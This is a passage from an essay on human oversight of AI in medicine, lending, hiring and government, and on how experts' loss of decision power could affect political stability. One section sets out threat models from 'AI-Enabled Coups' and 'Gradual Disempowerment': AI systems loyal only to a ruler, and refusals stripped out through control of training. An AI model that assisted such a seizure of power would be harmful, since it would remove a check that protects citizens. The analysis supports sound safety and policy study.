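After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's results before AI and its results after AI was withdrawn. However, the inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and they might have improved with practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

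Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital whose software breaks down for a few months, but less reassuring about reviewers, who work with AI every day.

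### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policy documents and court cases from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because a nominal check can satisfy the first kind of rule and officials with real discretion often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

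Oversight can also make a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the software is pointless unless it changes some sentences, and that is the influence that worried the court.

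Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

The evidence on judges is weaker than it looks, because a judge who departs from a risk score may be considering something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Human review can therefore work, and Green's demand for evidence in each case is more convincing than the general claim that people cannot do it.

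### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's research service tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), had 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

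The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either without advice or with advice from a generic or fair model, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well.

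The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They tended to favour women when they worked without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI.

The reviewers often overruled the AI, however. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. But overruling it did not remove its bias, and their own preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

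The incentives may have affected the result. The professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, so participants had a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice. Real employers can have similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

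### Software that fewer people read

Evidence from programming suggests that lighter human review doesn't always do visible harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. The average developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

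The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid, or "reverted", fell slightly. One would expect it to have risen if human review had been catching many serious errors. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

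He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that quality held up. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The measure therefore misses hidden defects and code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Reverts became a smaller share of all changes, but the number per developer still grew by an estimated 40 per cent.

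Even if quality held up, the AI reviewers may have caught the errors people used to catch, so it is unclear how much the remaining human approvals contributed. Reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, and nobody can tell from the records how many of those reviewers had read the code.

The result may not carry over to professions such as lending, where mistakes are harder to see. Faulty code often fails in ways users notice, and the company can usually undo the change.

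### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who prevents few errors can still be useful to an organisation as somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

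Green discusses a possible example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

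The detective could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether a careful person in the same job could have prevented the harm. A careful detective probably could have, so he deserved some of the blame, though not all of it. A doctor with ten seconds per file could not have, and would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

Courts and regulators may soon have to decide such cases in medicine. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Making signatories strictly liable, as Lovén proposes, would encourage careful review only if they could also refuse cases they had no time to read.

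### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

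The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Wilson and colleagues note that most uses of AI probably fall outside the article because a person plays some part in them. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent token reviews with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The German bank's loan consultants could not have met this standard.

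In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, the German credit register. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Customers therefore keep their protection even when a person at the lender reviews the score, if the score largely determines the outcome. The court did not specify how much reliance counts as heavy.

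Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions an employer could answer, such as whether overseers can adjust a ranking of candidates outside a few predefined exceptions, and whether the supplier uses overseers' disagreements with the system to improve it.

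Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed bad advice. The requirement is also hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can show that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer without knowing what the right decision would have been, and people disagree about that in matters such as fair hiring.

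These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and lending, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

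### How to test a reviewer

An organisation can measure *c* and *f* by planting cases whose answers it knows. The tax office could slip 100 wrong assessments and 1,000 correct ones into the clerk's ordinary work over a year. Suppose she corrects 40 of the wrong assessments and spoils 15 of the correct ones, so that *c* is 40 per cent and *f* is 1.5 per cent. If the software gets 3 per cent of real assessments wrong, she removes 12 errors from every 1,000 and adds about 15.

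That result would suggest, but not prove, that her review does slightly more harm than good. With 1,000 correct test cases, the true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.3 per cent, and at the lower end her review would do more good than harm. Narrowing that range would take more test cases, and these 1,100 would already take her about 183 hours at ten minutes each. The office would also have to make the planted errors as hard to spot as real ones and intercept them before they reached taxpayers.

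A cheaper option is to log each case. The office could record the software's answer, the clerk's answer, the time she spent and, where possible, what happened later. This would show whether her overrides were usually right, but it would not reveal the errors she missed. Logging can also discourage disagreement if only overrides require an explanation. Allegheny County, for example, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Asking the clerk to explain a random sample of her approvals as well would narrow the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing.

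The office could find out how much the software influences the clerk by having her record her own answer before she sees the software's, as the radiologists at Urbanside did. Green cites evidence that this can also improve decisions, and it gives reviewers practice at working unaided. But it takes as long as doing the job without AI, so doing it for every case would cancel much of the saving. Doing it for 5 per cent of 10,000 cases a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 83 hours.

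Offices would need to repeat these tests, because reviewers' behavior changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

An organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly for the signature has little reason to pay for tests of whether the reviewer catches errors, since a bad result could help somebody sue it. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to inspect themselves lightly. A regulator could require test results before allowing the AI to be used, and again every year or two.

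## What status loss among experts could do to political stability

Politics could become less stable in two ways if experts lose their say over decisions. Some experts may resent the change and support parties that attack the established order. Governments and employers may also stop needing experts' cooperation, which would leave fewer people able to refuse an illegal or cruel order. Most of the evidence about resentment comes from voter surveys. The argument about refusal rests on history and predictions about AI, and it applies even if experts are content.

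### Perceived status and the populist right

Right-wing populist parties won less than 2 per cent of the vote in European national elections in 1980 and over 12 per cent by 2016. Gidron and Hall (2017) argue in *The Politics of Social Status* that this happened partly because some voters feel society respects them less than it used to. These voters may blame the government in office. They may like appeals to national greatness because their nationality gives them a standing that their job does not, or they may turn against immigrants and other groups they associate with the threat to their status.

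The data come from an international survey that asks people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder, so it measures how much respect people think they get, which may differ from how others see them. Gidron and Hall compared the answers with how people in 15 countries had voted. After allowing for occupation, education and income, they found that a person of medium-high perceived status had about a 6 per cent probability of voting for the populist right, compared with about 11 per cent for a person of medium-low perceived status. They also found that men without a college education had slipped down the ladder relative to everyone else in 10 of 12 countries between about 1990 and 2014.

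The survey questioned different people each time, so it cannot show that anyone changed their vote because their status fell. It is also weak evidence about experts, since a doctor who drops from the ninth step to the eighth is still well above most people. Gidron and Hall expected support for the populist right to be strongest a few steps above the bottom, among people who still have some standing to defend, but the data showed this less clearly than they had expected. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) similarly links far-right support to people who feel they have something to lose. Experts have a great deal to lose, but the figures of 6 and 11 per cent are based on people's status when surveyed and do not measure how far it had fallen.

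Even a large loss of status among experts would directly change few votes. Suppose a country has 40 million voters, including 2 million professionals whose perceived status falls from medium-high to medium-low. If status explained the whole five-point difference, another 100,000 people would vote for the populist right, or 0.25 per cent of the electorate. That could decide a close election, but it would not destabilise a country unless the experts also influenced other people.

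### Workers who stay in a declining occupation

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied people who keep their jobs while their occupation shrinks. Routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, make up about 25 to 30 per cent of the workforce in rich democracies. Technology reduces their numbers gradually, mostly because employers hire fewer new ones, and many existing workers stay until they retire.

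Kurer used surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom that questioned the same people repeatedly, and compared those who stayed in routine work with those who left it by different paths. People who moved to better jobs probably already differed from their colleagues before they moved. To make the groups more alike, he gave more weight to people whose path was unusual for someone with their background. This method can correct only for differences that the surveys recorded.

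Kurer concludes that a sense of falling behind the rest of society drives support for right-wing populist parties, whereas unemployment and acute hardship do not. In his 2017 conference abstract for the same project, he adds that support for these parties "withers" as soon as voters leave their routine jobs, whether they end up better or worse off.

This is the closest parallel in the research to an expert in a ceremonial role, who also keeps a secure job as its standing falls. If the finding applied to experts, a licence that protects their income could prolong their resentment by keeping them in the job, and compensation would not help much. But the two groups differ in important ways. A payroll clerk in a shrinking occupation still does the payroll, while the German bank's loan consultants lost the central part of their work. Routine workers also have less money. Kurer and Palier's article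 for LSE Business Review reports that the people most likely to vote for the radical right were those whose jobs were most at risk from automation and whose incomes barely covered the month or fell short. Few radiologists are in that position, and professionals belonged to the part of the workforce that had been growing.

### Surveys about AI

AI may change who feels threatened. Earlier automation mainly affected routine manual and clerical work, but in Britain, exposure to generative AI rises with the skill an occupation requires, according to *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025).

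In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz (2025) analysed a survey of 23,420 people in 27 countries who were working or wanted to work. It asked how likely they thought it was that a robot, software or AI would replace their job within five years. About a third thought it likely, and graduates were nearly as worried as everyone else. Graduates who felt at risk were about 3 percentage points more likely to support a populist or radical right party than graduates who did not. Knotz found no significant difference among people without a degree.

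The fieldwork ended just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so these graduates were not reacting to the systems that now threaten their work. Knotz also did not measure authoritarian attitudes, which he thinks may explain most of the link. People who already distrust the establishment may expect worse from technology.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He found no significant link between expecting AI to replace one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This does not necessarily contradict Knotz, because Jacobs's main analysis combines workers of all education levels. Many of those who expected to be replaced were also optimistic about their industry. Of those who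 valued their job mainly for its status and expected AI to replace them, 54 per cent thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their field.

British workers who thought AI would damage jobs across their industry were more likely to believe that the political and economic system is "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its status or for its own sake, as many experts probably do. Jacobs stresses that he cannot tell which belief came first.

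Two European studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* measures exposure to AI by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation, and finds more support for the radical right in exposed occupations across 26 countries. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect higher earnings, which should weaken their support for redistribution and the parties that advocate it. Both could be right if some exposed workers are resentful and others expect to earn more. American opinion in August 2026 fits the second group better. In a poll reported in Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, four in ten workers who earned $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000.

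Worry about AI does not always lead to political action either. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, some of whom first read an invented political statement about AI and automation. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample actually signed one. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Public feeling may have hardened in the two years since the survey.

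Most of the evidence on resentment therefore concerns routine workers, and the newer studies mostly cover job loss or general exposure to AI. None compares experts' votes before and after they lost the power to decide but kept their titles.

### Too many candidates for elite positions

A small number of disappointed experts could matter more if they became leaders. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when more people expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this "elite overproduction" and compares it to a game of musical chairs in which the number of players keeps growing. The losers are educated, ambitious and well connected, and some of them organise popular discontent against the people who got the chairs. In simplified form, his measure of instability, which he took from the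 sociologist Jack Goldstone, is:

political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state's finances

Because the three factors are multiplied, frustrated lawyers should cause little trouble in a country with prosperous workers and a solvent government. AI could increase competition within the elite by reducing the number of elite positions. Suppose 10,000 graduates a year compete for 8,000 professional positions, so 2,000 miss out. If AI cuts the positions to 4,000, then 6,000 miss out, three times as many, even though the number of graduates is the same.

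On this theory, ceremonial roles might even make politics more stable, because doctors who wanted the title and salary would keep both. Those who wanted influence may still feel cheated. The greater danger would come from graduates who never get a position.

Turchin predicted in 2010 that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the next decade, and his supporters regard the unrest of 2020 as confirmation. Critics reply that a prediction of growing instability is too vague to be strong evidence for his theory, and that there are too few well-documented crises in history to establish general laws. They also object that a researcher who can choose among many indicators may find one that fits. For example, one of Turchin's measures of competition within the American elite was the cost of tuition at Yale compared with workers' wages. Many rich countries have also expanded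 their universities enormously without a breakdown of order.

### People whose cooperation a ruler needs

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy both resigned instead of obeying. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon left office the following August.

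Rulers and employers depend on officials, lawyers, doctors and soldiers to carry out their decisions, which gives these people some power to stop a bad one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed many people's help, and some of them may refuse or warn others. Leaders would need far fewer people if they had AI systems that were loyal only to them and could do the work of soldiers and officials.

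A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If a plan needs *n* people, and each independently has a probability *p* of refusing, then

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, a plan that needs 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one refusal, compared with about 5 per cent for a plan that needs 5 people. Real refusals are not independent, because one resignation can encourage others and a careful plotter picks loyal people. A single refusal may not stop the plan, as Bork's conduct showed, but it can alert everyone else.

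Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without a coup or AI with hostile aims. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and willingness to serve. If AI replaced more and more of that work, each government and company might act sensibly in its own interests yet have less reason to consider what people want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption. How much of this applies to experts also depends on their position, since a government can survive the disapproval of translators more easily than that of its army.

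Professional codes make it easier for experts to refuse their employers. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI is how bosses wage war on “professions”*, notes that lawyers, accountants, doctors and some engineers answer to bodies that can often bar them from practice for misconduct. An accountant who could lose her licence for signing false accounts has a reason to refuse even if her employer offers her a bonus. She can also tell the employer that any other accountant would face the same penalty. Software doesn't face that penalty because it has no licence. Doctorow thinks employers dream of turning AI's users into "reverse centaurs", his term for people who assist a machine rather than being assisted by one.

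A ceremonial role preserves some of this power, because experts can still withhold a signature that the law requires. Suppose a government wants to cut off benefits to people who have criticised it, and the law requires an official to sign each decision that the software produces. The official could stop the process by refusing to sign, but would first have to notice the pattern, which is unlikely if they spend only a few seconds on each case. A general failure to catch errors is therefore also a political problem. The official would also need some protection from dismissal, and colleagues who would also refuse. If the law let software issue the decisions directly, as the bank's system did with loans, the government would not need the official's signature.

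AI systems could refuse illegal orders too, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build them to refuse to help with coups. Bribes and threats might work less well on a well-designed system than on a person. But someone who gained control of its training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas a ruler has to win over human officials one by one.

### Professions that used their power badly

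Experts do not always refuse when they should. Under a Nazi law of 1933, German courts made up of one judge and two doctors ordered the forced sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary conditions. About 400,000 people were sterilised, and close to half of all German doctors joined the Nazi party. Both professions had real authority and long traditions of ethics, and many of their members used that authority to do what the regime wanted.

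Professions also refuse for selfish reasons. In July 1962 most doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan closed their practices for about three weeks to protest against an elected government's new public health insurance scheme. They feared for their independence and their incomes. A profession's ability to refuse can act as a check on power, but it can also obstruct a democratic decision.

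These cases weaken the idea that experts are a reliable safeguard, but they don't show that removing experts would be harmless. A regime that persuades most doctors may still have to hide things from the rest or offer them something. Some rulers also drop plans because they expect officials to resist. These abandoned plans leave little trace in the record, so nobody can judge how much protection experts provide by counting their refusals.

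### The French noble and the British monarch

Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that French peasants hated their nobles so much because the nobles had kept their privileges after they stopped governing. Feudal obligations were heavier in much of Germany, where there was no revolution, but German lords still governed their districts. In France, the king's officials had taken over that work. French nobles no longer kept order or looked after the poor, but they still collected dues and avoided many taxes. Peasants had put up with these privileges in return for being governed, and resented them once the nobles gave them nothing in exchange.

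Walter Bagehot thought that an office with little power could still be useful. In *The English Constitution* (1867), he divided the British government into "efficient" parts, such as the cabinet, which governed, and "dignified" parts, above all the monarchy, which won people's loyalty. Ordinary people could understand a queen more easily than a cabinet, and many believed that she ruled, so the real rulers could change without alarming anyone. He also thought the monarchy depended on mystery and would suffer if people examined it too closely.

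Neither account proves a general rule. French peasants were more likely than German ones to own their land, which made the dues more irritating, as Tocqueville himself argued. Many French nobles also still served as judges and army officers. Bagehot described one monarchy that survived, but other monarchies with little power have fallen.

| | French noble | British monarch | Licensed expert who no longer decides |
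|---|---|---|---|
| What people pay | Dues, and the taxes that nobles avoid | The cost of the royal household | Fees, or higher prices and premiums |
| Who decides | The king's officials | The cabinet, which answers to Parliament | Software and the company that controls it |
| What the public thinks | Nobles no longer govern | Many believe the monarch rules | Usually, that the expert decided |
| What the role still provides | Very little | Advice and a focus for loyalty | Sometimes explanation or responsibility for errors |

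An expert who signs off on an AI's decisions initially resembles Bagehot's monarch, since people may accept a decision more calmly if they believe a doctor made it. But Parliament could dismiss the cabinet that governed behind the monarch, while the doctor's signature may hide a software supplier that patients have never heard of and cannot remove. The signature also implies that a doctor judged the case. If patients discover that nobody read the file, they have a reason to feel deceived that Bagehot's readers did not have when they learned that the cabinet governed.

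After such a discovery, Tocqueville's comparison fits better. An insurance doctor who signs refusals unread keeps a legally protected privilege without doing the work that justified it, while the patient helps pay the doctor and bears the consequences of the refusal. Resentment could spread from the individual doctor to the licence itself, and then to experts who still do their work properly. However, an expert's privileges are smaller than a noble's, and people can admire the years of training behind them. Bagehot's account still fits experts who are open about the software and whom people value for something else, as chess spectators value grandmasters. It would also fit a doctor who told patients that software had made the diagnosis and then helped them decide what to do.

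Researchers could test which reaction is more common by telling a random half of a group of patients that software makes a decision and a doctor only signs it. They could ask both halves how much they trust the decision and whether the law should keep requiring a doctor to sign it. If support for the requirement were much lower among the patients who were told, the calm would depend on patients not knowing. If support were similar in both halves, patients would be getting something from the doctor besides the decision.
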